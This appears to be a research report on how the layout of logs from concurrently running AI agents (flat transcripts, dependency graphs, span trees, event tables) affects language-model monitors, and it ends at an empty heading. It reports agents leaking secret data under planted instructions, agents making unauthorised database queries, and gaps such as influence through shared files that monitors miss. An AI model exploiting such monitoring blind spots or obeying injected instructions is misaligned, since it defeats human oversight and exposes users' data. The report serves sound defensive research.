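# Structured graphs versus flat transcripts as input for language-model monitors of concurrent agents

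## Concurrent runs and four ways to write them down

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to read files, search the web, run commands or send messages. After each call, it reads the result and chooses its next action. The software around the agent logs these actions. A monitor is a second language model that reads the log and judges whether anything went wrong or was unsafe. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, in which a language model scores recorded runs for reasoning, tool use and safety, among other things.

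A language model takes in text as one sequence, so the log must first be written out as text, which programmers call serialization. A single agent's actions can be listed in the order they happened. When several agents work at once, the usual practice is still to make one list sorted by time, called a flat transcript. The alternatives are a graph of which actions relied on which, a tree from a tracing tool, and a table with one row per action. It is not obvious that a monitor judges better from any of these than from a flat transcript, and few experiments have compared them on runs where agents overlap.

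### Why agents now overlap

In a concurrent run, two or more agents act during the same period, so the order of some of their actions doesn't matter. Developers run agents concurrently mostly for speed. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that starts three to five subagents in parallel, each with its own context window (the text a model can see at one time). The subagents call three or more tools at once. Anthropic reports that this parallel work cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries, and that its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the word pieces that models process) as chats.

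In that 2025 system, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish before it went on, so the run had a coarse order, batch by batch. Anthropic also thought most coding work suited such a system less well than research did, because less of it splits into parallel parts. Its coding tool, Claude Code, has since become more concurrent. According to Anthropic's documentation, subagents that the main conversation starts now run in the background by default. The call that starts a subagent returns at once and the subagent's report arrives in a later turn, so the main agent can keep acting in the meantime. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* also lists a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, and an experimental feature, off by default, that lets a team of agents message each other directly.

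The logs of such runs come as several transcripts. The tool claude-code-log, for example, renders Claude Code logs for reading. According to its *Agents* documentation, each subagent's entries are in a separate file, and the tool inserts them under the call that started the subagent. The tool therefore determines the order in which a reader sees the entries.

### The running example

A planner agent starts two agents, A and B, at the same time. Agent A reads a secret file (event a1) and then writes a summary of it to disk (a2). Agent B looks up a recipient (b1) and then sends that person an email (b2). The monitor must determine whether the email could contain the secret.

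An event is one recorded action. To keep the example short, each tool call and its result count as one event, and p0 stands for the planner starting both agents. The planner has not seen the secret file. The log records the email's recipient but not its text, so the monitor cannot read the message and has to work out what B could have known.

The right answer is no, as long as the log is complete. B received nothing from A. The summary was on disk before the email went out, but B never opened it.

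### Happens-before

The reasoning behind that answer goes back to a 1978 paper on networks of computers. Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, set out to define "happened before" without using clocks, partly because real clocks do not keep perfect time. His definition has three parts:

- If one process does two things, the earlier one happened before the later one.
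- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If x happened before y and y happened before z, then x happened before z.

Two events are concurrent when neither happened before the other. Lamport also defined "happened before" in terms of influence, so that x happened before y if x could have affected y. This definition suits the monitor's question because that question is also about which events could have affected which others.

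In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to AI agents, where "there need not be a single meaningful global order of events". In their version, the processes are agents, users, tools and services. They add the rule that a tool call happens before its result, and the result happens before any later event that uses it.

In the running example, p0 happens before a1, which happens before a2, and p0 also happens before b1, which happens before b2. None of A's events is ordered relative to any of B's. An ordering that leaves some pairs unordered in this way is a partial order. A linear extension is a complete sequence of the events that respects the partial order, and the example has six. Sorting the four actions by clock time gives a1, b1, a2, b2. A program that inserts each agent's work as a block would produce a1, a2, b1,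 b2. The sequence b1, b2, a1, a2 is also valid, and in it the email is sent before anyone opens the file. A monitor that treats every earlier event on the page as a possible influence would treat the email as suspicious in the first two sequences but not in the third, although what each agent knew is the same in all three.

Lamport pointed out that the events themselves determine only the partial order, and that a complete sequence depends on the choice of clocks and on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. Accurate timestamps can still rule out an influence, though they cannot show that one took place. For example, an email sent before A opened the file cannot contain what A found there.

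Agents complicate this in two ways. Lamport assumed that each process does one thing at a time, but a subagent that calls three tools at once has unordered events of its own. He remarked that extending the definition to a process that splits would be trivial. The more serious complication is that the happens-before relation misses any influence the log doesn't record. In one of Lamport's examples, a person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend, who enters a request on another. The system may put the friend's request first, because the phone call is not in its records. Agents can also influence each other outside the log, for example through a file that both can open.

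### As a flat transcript

Here is the run in the form most monitors would get it:

```
10:00:00  planner  start_agents  A, B
10:00:02  A        read_file     merger_plan.txt (secret)
10:00:03  B        find_contact  Reyes
10:00:06  A        write_file    summary.txt
10:00:08  B        send_email    to Reyes
```

The transcript shows which agent did what and when, but the reader has to infer which of the earlier lines B knew about when it sent the email. That inference is easy to get wrong. In a single agent's log, reading a secret file a few lines before sending an email is reason for suspicion, because the agent normally still has the file's contents in its context. Here the line just above the email describes work by a different agent in a different context. The transcript marks that difference only by the agent's name, and it doesn't show which lines could have occurred in a different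 order.

Palumbo and colleagues make the related complaint that existing guards for tool calls often keep the history as a linear trace and so cannot apply rules about what an action depended on.

### As a dependency graph

A dependency graph is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are events, or groups of events, and its edges run from an event to the later events that relied on it. One simple way to turn it into text is to list the nodes and then the edges:

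```
p0  planner starts A and B
a1  A reads merger_plan.txt (secret)
a2  A writes summary.txt
b1  B finds contact Reyes
b2  B emails Reyes

p0 -> a1
a1 -> a2
p0 -> b1
b1 -> b2
```

To answer the question, the reader follows the edges backwards from b2 to b1 and then to p0, where they end. The event a1 is not on this path, so the secret had no recorded route into the email. The list gives only the immediate links, so the reader has to chain them, which is easy with five events but harder with thousands.

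This version omits the times, so it doesn't show how long anything took or whether A and B were busy at the same moment. In the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, an edge means that one event *may* depend on another. The system treats every message a model produces as dependent on all the messages in the history it received. The edge from a1 to a2 therefore shows that A had the file in its history when it wrote the summary, but not whether the summary contains any of the secret. An extra edge makes the system block more than it needs to, and a missing edge leaves out part of what led to an action.

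Their experiments suggest that such a graph can help prevent data leaks. In five trials, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini read a document with planted instructions to send out top-secret data. With only a warning in its prompt, it leaked the data every time. When a program checked each action against rules, including one that traced dependencies back through the graph, nothing leaked. The trials are few and involve a single agent. They also relied on a program to follow the graph's edges, so they don't show whether a language model can follow them as reliably when they arrive as text.

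### As a span tree

Companies that run agents often have a third kind of record already. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, which developers first used for web services and now also apply to agents. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a beginning and an end. The email from the example would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "name": "send_email",
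  "span_id": "b2",
  "parent_id": "agent-B",
  "start_time": "10:00:08",
  "end_time": "10:00:09",
  "status": "Unset",
  "attributes": {"agent": "B", "to": "Reyes"},
  "links": []
}
```

OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains the fields. Each span has its own identifier and that of its parent, the operation it is part of. Attributes are labelled values that developers choose to attach. The status is Unset, Error or Ok. Unset is the default and means that the operation finished without an error, while Ok lets developers mark a success explicitly. Neither means that the operation was safe, since an email that leaks a secret can be delivered without an error.

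The parent identifiers connect the spans into a span tree, with one root span for the whole run and the others nested beneath it. In Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, a guide for developers who build on its agent software, a subagent's model requests and tool calls nest under the parent agent's tool call that started the subagent. Drawn that way, and without the model requests, the example becomes:

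```
planner run                      10:00:00 to 10:00:10
  start agent A                  10:00:00 to 10:00:07
    read_file merger_plan.txt    10:00:02 to 10:00:03
    write_file summary.txt       10:00:06 to 10:00:07
  start agent B                  10:00:00 to 10:00:09
    find_contact Reyes           10:00:03 to 10:00:04
    send_email to Reyes          10:00:08 to 10:00:09
```

The reader can see who delegated what to whom, how long each operation took and that the two agents overlapped. But nesting shows only which operation started another, not which could have affected another. The file read and the summary are siblings in this tree, so the reader has to infer from their times and common parent that one could have shaped the other. Wang and colleagues write that parent-child relations help make a trace "a causal account of agent behavior", which is fair for delegation but overstated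 for information that passes between branches.

OpenTelemetry does have a field for such connections. A link ties a span to one or more others and implies a causal relation, for instance between an operation that queues a job and the later one that runs it. Links are optional, so an empty field may mean that no influence occurred or that nobody recorded it. This matters most for designs such as Anthropic's agent teams, whose members communicate directly with each other, because a tree of which agent started which may not show the exchange. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) address this by recording the sending and receipt of each message as spans and connecting the two. In their worked example, a planner hands its plan to a coder, so the agents take turns.

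Anthropic's software also omits content by default. It records durations and the names of models and tools, but not what the agent read and wrote. File paths and shell commands appear only if the developer turns them on. With the default settings, the record would show that A called a file-reading tool and that B called an email-sending tool, but not that the file was secret, so a monitor could not answer the question.

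### As an event table

An event table has one row per event and labelled columns:

| event | time | agent | parent | type | detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0 | 10:00:00 | planner | none | start | starts A and B |
| a1 | 10:00:02 | A | p0 | tool call | read_file, merger_plan.txt (secret) |
| b1 | 10:00:03 | B | p0 | tool call | find_contact, Reyes |
| a2 | 10:00:06 | A | p0 | tool call | write_file, summary.txt |
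| b2 | 10:00:08 | B | p0 | tool call | send_email, to Reyes |

This is close to the flat transcript, with the rows in the same order. The labels make it easier to pick out all of B's rows, and the parent column shows that A and B have a common origin. The reader must still combine the agent and time columns to infer that a1 came before a2 within A's own work, and must also infer that no row connects A to B.

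In this table, the parent column names the event that started the agent. If it instead named the previous event within the same agent, a2 would have a1 as its parent and the table would contain the same four edges as the graph. However, when an event relied on two others, as when a planner merges two reports, a column that holds one value per cell can't record both. Further columns can help. The spans of Seyedghorban and colleagues carry a message identifier and the names of the sending and receiving agents. A table with those columns would show whether the log holds any message between A and B, but not any influence that no column covers.

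### The question, and three tasks that differ

A clean comparison would keep the concurrent run, the monitor and the thing to judge the same, and test whether the monitor judges correctly more often with the graph, the tree or the table than with the flat transcript. Real comparisons are seldom that clean. A graph usually includes facts that the transcript lacks, and the program or model that built it may have made mistakes, so a difference in the results can come from the layout, the extra facts or the errors.

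The answer may also depend on the task. In detecting misconduct, the monitor is not told whether anything is wrong. The running example is a detection task, in which the monitor can fail by missing a leak or by flagging an innocent email.

Failure attribution means identifying which agent and which step caused a run to fail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) give a formal definition, taken from earlier work, in *A Survey on AgentOps*, a review of how people operate and maintain agent systems. Let σ be the run, and let f(σ) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let g(σ, i) be the run after step i is replaced with a normal one. Step i is at fault if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1. Wang, Li and colleagues consider this too narrow, because a run can reach the right result and still contain errors along the way. The definition also misses misconduct in successful runs. If an agent completes its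 task but leaks a file, f(σ) = 1, so no step counts as faulty.

The formula also assumes that the steps form one numbered sequence. In the running example, the third event is b1 if events are in time order, but a2 if each agent's work is written out as a block. Identifying a step by its agent and that agent's turn number avoids the ambiguity, provided the agent does one thing at a time. Most of the direct evidence on input formats concerns failure attribution in runs where agents take turns, so the problem rarely comes up there, and the results apply to misconduct in concurrent runs only by analogy.

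Checking an ordering rule is a narrower task than either. The rule might require an agent to get approval before calling a protected service, or require a security scan before any push of code, a case that Palumbo and colleagues studied with a coding assistant. Suppose A runs the scan while B pushes the code without waiting for the result. By chance, the scan may have the earlier timestamp in one run and the later one in the next, but it doesn't affect the push in either. If the rule is meant to make the push depend on the scan's result, B broke it both times, and a monitor that relies on timestamps will catch only the run in which the scan came later.

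## What each format can preserve, add or hide

### Order that a flat transcript adds

A flat transcript has to put either the scan or the push first, even when neither affects the other. It also has to put every other pair of unordered events in some order, and a concurrent run has many.

In the running example, the planner's event always comes first, which leaves two events by A and two by B to arrange. The six linear extensions are:

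```
a1 a2 b1 b2
a1 b1 a2 b2
a1 b1 b2 a2
b1 a1 a2 b2
b1 a1 b2 a2
b1 b2 a1 a2
```

In five of the six layouts, the read of the secret (a1) comes before the email (b2), so a reader who relies on position would wrongly suspect the email.

If A has m events and B has n, arranging them means choosing which of the m + n positions go to A, so the number of linear extensions is (m + n)! / (m! n!). For two agents with ten events each, that is 184,756. If the secret read is A's first event and the email is B's last, the read comes before the email in every sequence except the one where B finishes before A starts. A third agent with ten events raises the count to about 5.6 trillion. Sorting by clock time doesn't select a sequence at random, so these counts are not probabilities, but they show how little can be inferred from an event's position in a transcript.

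A transcript of twenty events, ten from each of two agents, puts 190 pairs of events in order. If the agents never communicate, the order matters only for the 90 pairs in which both events belong to the same agent. The order of the other 100 pairs reflects only timing.

The order that a flat transcript adds to concurrent events should make no difference for most safety rules. In *SafePar*, Grewal, Godfrey and colleagues (2026) check rules on microservices, the small programs that together make up a web application. In their example, the application must log any request to delete a production database, then ask several reviewers in parallel and get at least two approvals. They give two logs of one run that differ only in how the reviewers' events interleave, and both logs satisfy the rule. They argue that the same holds for most safety rules of interest.

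Their checker is a program, but one could adapt the argument into an easy test for a language-model monitor. An evaluator can show the monitor several linear extensions of the same run, without clock times. If its verdict changes, the monitor is relying on order that the layout added.

The observed order of events is still worth keeping. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, which records multi-agent runs so that developers can replay them. SymTrace stores the observed order separately from the dependency graph because the graph may allow several valid schedules, only one of which occurred.

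### Order that a span tree hides

In a variant of the example, agent A saves its summary in a folder that B can also open, and B reads the summary (event r) just before it sends the email. The secret can now reach the email through a1, a2, r and b2. This run has three linear extensions, since b1 can come anywhere before r, and the secret read precedes the email in all three. In the original example it did so in five out of six, so the order of events in a flat transcript does little to distinguish the dangerous run from the innocent one.

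The span tree, without its times, looks like this:

```
planner run
  start agent A
    read_file merger_plan.txt (secret)
    write_file summary.txt
  start agent B
    find_contact Reyes
    read_file summary.txt
    send_email to Reyes
```

The tree has one more line than before but no connection between its branches. If B had opened an unrelated file instead, the tree would have the same shape. The only sign of the route is that one file name appears in both branches. Anthropic's software leaves file paths off by default, which removes even that sign.

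| Format | Does it show the route through the file? |
|---|---|
| Flat transcript | Yes, if it includes file names and the reader matches them |
| Dependency graph | Yes, if the builder drew an edge from the write to the read |
| Span tree | Not through nesting, but a link or matching file names can show it |
| Event table | Not in the parent column, but columns for files read and written can show it |

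A flat transcript with file names can therefore do better here than a graph built only from messages. Such a graph may even mislead, because a reader who follows the edges back from the email would find no path to the secret and conclude that the email was safe.

Computer scientists who check concurrent programs call the missing edge "reads-from". *State Space Estimation for DPOR-based Model Checkers (Extended Version)* (2025), which concerns tools that explore the different ways a concurrent program can run, defines it as a relation that connects each read to the one write that supplied its value. The paper also keeps the order of the writes to each location. A monitor of concurrent agents needs both. If A saves a harmless outline as summary.txt and then overwrites it with the secret, the monitor has to know which version B read, and the file name alone doesn't show that.

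Palumbo and colleagues ran into the same problem with a personal assistant that served several people through different channels but kept one memory for all of them. Health details from a private conversation could surface when a manager asked about scheduling. They split the assistant into four agents, each with its own files, and let them communicate only through a tool that their system checked. This removed the hidden channel, so they didn't need to record it. A monitor that reads a log afterwards can't change the system in this way.

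Shared data can also cause a fault when information fails to pass between agents. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, treats each agent operation as a read, then a period of text generation that can last seconds or minutes, then a write. In a constructed example, a booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the booking agent then books the 14th. Khan's rule flags an operation i when another agent's operation j changed the same item in the meantime:

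```
read time of i  <  write time of j  <  write time of i
value that i read  ≠  value that j wrote
```

Nothing passed from the date change to the booking, so a dependency graph has no edge between them. Applying the rule requires times and values. A transcript sorted by time can supply the times, but the node-and-edge list in the running example omits them.

### Possible and actual influence

In the shared-file run, the path from the secret to the email doesn't prove that the email contained the secret. A may have left it out of the summary, or B may have ignored it. The happens-before relation shows only which events could have affected others. Using it to prevent leaks is cautious, but it can flag emails that don't contain the secret.

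Palumbo and colleagues measured that price on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions planted in documents and other tool outputs try to redirect an agent. Their agent ran on GPT-4o, with a simple defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool outputs. They then added two alternative sets of rules, both of which used the same kind of event graph:

| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
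|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Plus a bar on consequential actions once the context contains untrusted content | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Plus checks on whether the user requested each action and where its details came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The stricter rule treats everything in the agent's context as a possible influence on its next action. It stopped slightly more attacks than the finer checks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The tests used one agent. When several agents pass reports to each other, untrusted content can reach more of their contexts, so the drop in completed tasks may well be larger.

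Khan measured the same gap for outdated reads by checking how often an agent would have decided differently with the current value when the detector flagged a read. The rate depended on the agent's role, from 0% for an agent that produced its work independently to 100% for one whose job was to assess. A monitor that reports every flagged read as a harmful error would therefore be wrong about the independent agent.

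A more direct test of influence is to repeat the run with the secret removed and see whether the email changes, but a model may write a different email anyway. SymTrace reduces this problem by feeding the recorded model and tool results back to the agents up to a chosen point, then letting the run continue live. On 536 failed runs, Luan and colleagues found that replay reproduced the original failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was zero in both cases. A single rerun without the secret is therefore weak evidence about whether the secret influenced the email, and a monitor that has to decide quickly will seldom have time for several.

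Even when one agent clearly relied on another, the order of events doesn't show whether the information kept its meaning. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) points out that a correctly ordered handoff can still turn "filtered records" into "all records". The graph would look the same whether or not this happened, so the monitor also needs the content of the messages.

### The case that a new layout adds nothing

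Suppose the flat log already gives each event an identifier, names its agent and lists the earlier events it used. A short program can then turn the log into a graph, and the graph can't contain anything that the log lacked. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the truth about the run, X the log and f(X) any rewriting of the log. Then

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

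where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A perfect reader would do at least as well with the log as with the graph.

Any advantage of the graph must then come from the limits of real readers, which is plausible. To trace the email's history in a flat log, the reader finds the email, notes which event it relied on, searches for that event and repeats the process, possibly across thousands of lines. A list of edges puts all the connections in one place. But the gain isn't guaranteed, since language models can give different answers when the same graph is written out differently.

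The objection no longer applies when the builder uses facts that the log lacks. For example, software can record which messages a model received at each call, which may be impossible to reconstruct from a plain list of messages. In one of Khan's cases, the runtime cancels an agent's operation after another agent has already used its output. To detect this, the record must show which operations were cancelled and whose output each operation used. Without those two fields, a program can only flag every value that no surviving operation wrote. That catches all the real cases but also flags harmless reads of values that existed before logging began. Recording the initial values as writes removes those false alarms, but changing the layout of the existing record would not.

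*Beyond Corrected Memory* instead treats a check's result as unknown when a structured record lacks a required link. A monitor that reads graphs could do the same when the record may be missing edges.

### Ordering questions that code can answer

A program that can build a dependency graph can usually also search it without a language model. In a single search, it can check whether any path connects the secret to the email, which takes time proportional to the number of events and edges.

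The system by Palumbo and colleagues works this way. To collect the edges, it intercepts the software calls that produce events and notes what went into each one. Besides linking a model's reply to its whole input, it follows three rules:

- A tool's result depends on the call and on any messages that the tool read.
- A message to another agent depends on the incoming message that gave rise to it.
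- A new message from a user depends on the latest message the user could see. Palumbo and colleagues call this a convention, since the user may not be responding to that message.

The rules are in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. Here is a version for the running example, which leaves out their extra condition that untrusted content must also be involved:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
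HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(e)      :- ExternalSend(e), HasSecret(e).
```

An event gets the label HasSecret if it is a sensitive input or depends on an event that has the label. The system blocks any labeled message to an outsider. In the original run, the label spreads from a1 to a2 and stops. In the shared-file run, it continues through r to b2, and the system blocks the email if Reyes is an outsider. The label reaches b2 only if the graph includes the edge from a2 to r.

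The same approach handles the scan and the push. In Palumbo and colleagues' coding case study, a scan covers an edit only if the scan's history includes that edit, and the push must depend on the scan. That case involved one coding assistant, but they also tested a drug-safety system that runs five specialised agents at the same time. Its agents had to get approval before querying a database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials with instructions alone, and none with the checks in place. All 15 final answers were correct in both conditions. This is direct evidence that code can enforce an ordering rule on agents that run concurrently, though it involves only one system and one kind of rule.

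A complete log can also contain events that an agent could not have known about when it acted. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with a testing agent, a security agent and a committer that decides whether to merge a code change. The testing agent reports a pass, then finds a failure and sends a second report, which is still in transit when the committer decides. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure report comes before the merge, so a monitor that relies on the log would block the merge. Bollig's rule uses only the information that had reached the committer, so it allows the merge.

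The better verdict depends on what the monitor is meant to judge. The committer didn't ignore a warning, but the code it merged is still faulty. A monitor needs a record of what the committer saw to judge its conduct, and also needs a record of the later failure to judge the outcome.

Bollig uses vector clocks to track what each agent could know. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent, showing how many of that agent's events are in its own past. Every message carries the sender's counters, and the receiver keeps the larger number in each position. In the running example, with counters ordered planner, A, B, the email in the original run has the clock (1, 0, 2). The zero means none of A's events could have affected the email. In the shared-file run, the email would have the clock (1, 2, 3) if the file also passed on the counters, so both of A's events would be in its past. An event table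 could include these counters as columns, so a reader could compare two events without following a chain of edges.

Bollig proved that the method reaches the same verdict as the formal definition of the rule, and checked the core of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. For the code-review rule with four participants, the clocks and related data took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event to update and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The method orders events using only each agent's steps and the messages between agents, so it would miss any ordering that comes from a shared file unless the developer modelled the file as a participant.

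Khan's detectors cover shared data. A proof tool confirmed that they flag exactly the histories that match their formal rules. For cancelled operations, the proof concerns the broader rule, which can raise false alarms. The checker by Grewal and colleagues follows each parallel branch separately and combines the results once all have returned.

All of this code needs a precise rule and a record with the right fields. Code alone can't determine whether a summary reveals a merger plan. Palumbo and colleagues therefore let a Datalog rule call a language model for questions about meaning, such as whether a reply reveals why someone is unavailable. They acknowledge that a missed disclosure is a privacy breach and that the model's error rate under attack is unknown. A monitor could similarly use a program to select the events that could have reached an action and a model to judge their content.

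A language model can also help write the rules. Bollig asked a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra to write two workflows with such rules, three times each. All six final versions worked. In one run, the agent first applied a condition to the wrong participant's history, then corrected it after its own tests exposed the error.

### Inferring the order from several transcripts

Many logs don't record which steps depended on which. If agents have done the same task many times, a program can sometimes recover the dependencies by comparing the transcripts. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng et al., 2026) did this for cloud computing, where an agent sets up networks, servers and databases. An agent must create a network before it adds a switch or a security group, but it can add those two in either order. If successful runs show both orders, neither step needs the other. If one step always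 comes first, it may be a prerequisite, or the agents may just tend to do it first.

The method searches for partial orders that would make the observed transcripts likely. It represents each action by a list of numbers. One action must precede another if every number in its list is higher than the corresponding number in the other's list. If each action is higher in some positions, the two are unordered. With long enough lists, this can represent any partial order over a finite set of actions.

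To score a candidate order, the program goes through each transcript step by step. At each step it works out the frontier, which is the set of actions whose prerequisites are complete. The probability of the next action y is

p(y) = (1 − ε) × (1 + S(y))^β / Σ (1 + S(a))^β + ε / R.

S(y) is the number of remaining actions that depend on y, so the formula favours actions that unlock more work, and β controls how strongly. The sum runs over every action a on the frontier, and R is the number of remaining actions. The small constant ε allows for slips and logging errors. The first term is zero if y is not on the frontier. In the running example, once the planner has started both agents, a1 and b1 each unlock one further action, so they are equally likely to come next.

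The program samples many candidate orders and, by default, keeps a dependency if its probability is at least one third. The threshold is low because an unnecessary dependency only slows the task down, whereas a missing one can make it fail.

Scoring one step at a time also avoids counting all the linear extensions of each candidate, for which no efficient general method is known. Li and colleagues' method took two hours for a workflow of 22 tasks, and they estimated that a rival method that does count linear extensions would need over 1,000 hours.

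The method depends heavily on variety in the transcripts, measured as the share of truly unordered pairs that appear in both orders. When all of them did, the method's F1 score on cloud tasks was 0.95, against 0.60 for the best quick alternative. F1 combines the share of inferred dependencies that are correct with the share of true ones found. In a wider set of tests with different values of ε, F1 was 0.87 when 90% of the unordered pairs appeared in both orders, but only 0.41 when 80% did. The researchers controlled the variety by generating artificial transcripts from the known graphs, so results on logs from deployed agents may be less consistent.

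In principle, two transcripts, one with A's work first and one with B's, could be enough for the running example. But if A is always slower than B, the logs may never show both orders. The method also needs successful runs of a stable task with the same actions each time, so it suits routine cloud setup better than open-ended research.

If each action occurs only once in a single transcript, every pair of actions appears in only one order, so the transcript gives Li and colleagues' method no evidence that any two actions are independent. Some systems instead have a language model infer a graph from one log, which introduces the model's own mistakes. Li and colleagues' method is also limited for monitoring because it recovers what a task normally requires, which can differ from what happened in a particular run. If B opened A's summary only once, and the task never required it, a graph of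 the usual prerequisites could omit the step that leaked the secret.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To show that a graph, tree or table helps a monitor because of its layout, an experiment has to meet four conditions.

1. Every format should contain the same information, including message content, times and identifiers. A practical check is whether a program can rebuild each version from any of the others. If only the graph shows that B read A's file, the experiment tests the value of that fact.

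2. The inputs should be of comparable length. Span records repeat their field names for every operation, while a graph with short labels may leave out most of the text. A model may do better with the graph simply because it has less to read. If the lengths have to differ, a flat transcript shortened to the same length makes a useful control.

3. The same model should read every version, with the same instructions and number of calls. Suppose one monitor reads the transcript once, while another examines each branch of a graph separately and then combines its findings. The second monitor has had more attempts at the problem. Any model calls used to build the graph belong in the comparison as well.

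4. The builder should create the structure without first judging where the fault lies. If it marks suspicious steps, or drops A's branch because it considers that branch irrelevant, it has already done part of the monitor's job. It should apply the same procedure to innocent and faulty runs alike, without knowing which is which.

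## Experiments on how language models read graphs written as text

The same graph can be written as text in many ways. Its edges can be listed in any order, its nodes can have any names, and it can be written as a sentence, a grid of zeros and ones, or code. A program could rebuild each version from any other, so they all contain the same information. This makes graphs convenient for testing how much layout alone affects a language model. Researchers keep the graph and the question fixed and change only the text.

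These experiments measure how reliably a language model reads a graph written as text. A monitor that receives a dependency graph in this form must be able to read it before the graph can help. The graphs in the experiments don't come from agents, and none of the experiments compares a graph with a flat transcript.

### An early comparison

*Talk Like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) compared nine ways of writing a graph as text. One listed the edges as pairs of numbers, and another listed each node's neighbours. Most of the others described the nodes as people and the edges as ties such as friendship or co-authorship. The paper asked language models basic questions about the graphs: whether two nodes share an edge, how many neighbours a node has and which they are, how many nodes and edges there are, and whether the graph contains a cycle.

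Accuracy depended heavily on how the graph was written as text. PaLM 62B, a Google model, listed a node's neighbours correctly 19.8% of the time when the graph was written as a list of pairs, 53.8% when it was written as a list by node, and 4.0% when it was written as friendships. Fatemi and colleagues think the list by node did best because it puts everything relevant to the question in one place. Across all tasks and styles of prompt, the gap between the best and worst encoding ranged from 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points.

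Node names and the wording of the question also affected accuracy. Numbered nodes helped when the answer was a number, while people's names sometimes worked better for other questions. PaLM 2 XXS, a smaller model, scored 42.8% when asked whether an edge existed and 60.8% when asked about a friendship instead, with the graph's text unchanged.

These models are now old, and they were bad at the tasks. The correct answer was "no" for about 54% of the edge questions, so always answering "no" would have beaten PaLM 62B, whose best score on them was 49.0%. Small changes in wording may affect a model that is close to guessing more than they would affect a better one. The study is good evidence that layout can matter, but its numbers are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a current monitor.

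### Labels, structure and syntax

Fatemi and colleagues' encodings often differed in several ways at once. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Serialization*, a paper first posted in November 2025, separate three choices that go into writing a graph:

- Node labels are the names or numbers of the nodes.
- Computational structure is the way the text describes the connections, and the order in which it lists them.
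- Syntax is the surface style, such as plain text, JSON (a common data format) or Python code.

They tested three structures. Here is the planner's run, with its four edges, in each of them:

```
edge list        (p0, a1), (a1, a2), (p0, b1), (b1, b2)

adjacency list   p0: a1, b1
                 a1: a2
                 b1: b2

matrix               p0  a1  a2  b1  b2
                 p0   0   1   0   1   0
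                 a1   0   0   1   0   0
                 a2   0   0   0   0   0
                 b1   0   0   0   0   1
                 b2   0   0   0   0   0
```

The matrix has a cell for every pair of nodes, whether or not they share an edge, so a graph with n nodes needs n² cells. One of the paper's example graphs has 19 nodes and 33 edges, and its matrix has 361 cells. A log of 1,000 events would need a million cells, nearly all zeros if each event has only a few direct dependencies.

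Herbst and colleagues tested six models on 49 tasks from a benchmark called Erdős, with 100 graphs per task. They set the temperature to zero and collected more than 1.5 million answers. Two of the models were ordinary Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Another two were G1 models, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning those Qwen models on Erdős tasks. The fine-tuning had raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 34% to 69%. The last two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters.

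#### Shuffled lists

In a sorted edge list, all the edges that start from a node are next to each other. Shuffling scatters them, so to find a node's neighbours the model has to scan the whole list or put it back in order first, and it can make mistakes in either. An adjacency list keeps each node's neighbours on one line however much one shuffles it. Shuffling should therefore hurt edge lists more, and on average it did. The effect is clear in the task of listing a node's neighbours, but it disappears in topological sorting, where the model has to put the nodes of a directed graph in an order that respects every edge:

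| Task and model | Edge list, sorted | Edge list, shuffled | Adjacency list, sorted | Adjacency list, shuffled | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, Qwen-7B | 72.0% | 52.1% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 32.0% |
| Neighbours, G1-7B | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 39.0% |
| Topological sorting, G1-7B | 74.0% | 74.3% | 62.0% | 66.6% | 16.0% |

Topological sorting is the closest of these tasks to a monitor's problem, because a topological order of a dependency graph is one of its linear extensions. On this task, shuffling the edges made no difference to G1-7B, and the adjacency list gave worse results than the edge list. The ordinary Qwen-7B fell from 29.0% with a sorted edge list to 1.6% with a shuffled adjacency list. So the best layout for finding neighbours isn't always the best for working out an order. The adjacency list may do worse here because the task requires knowing what comes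 before each node, while an adjacency list shows what comes after it.

The largest model's accuracy varied much less with how the graph was written. On topological sorting, gpt-oss-120B scored 97.0% with a sorted edge list, 96.5% with a shuffled edge list, 97.3% with a shuffled adjacency list and 92.0% with a matrix.

Repeating information can also lower accuracy. A text version of an undirected graph can list each edge once or once in each direction. Listing both directions puts all of a node's neighbours together if the list is sorted, but doubles its length. gpt-oss-20B's accuracy at counting the edges in a sorted list fell from 97% to 73% when every edge appeared twice. A dependency graph that records each link under both events, as "relied on" in one place and "used by" in the other, would have the same redundancy.

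#### Syntax

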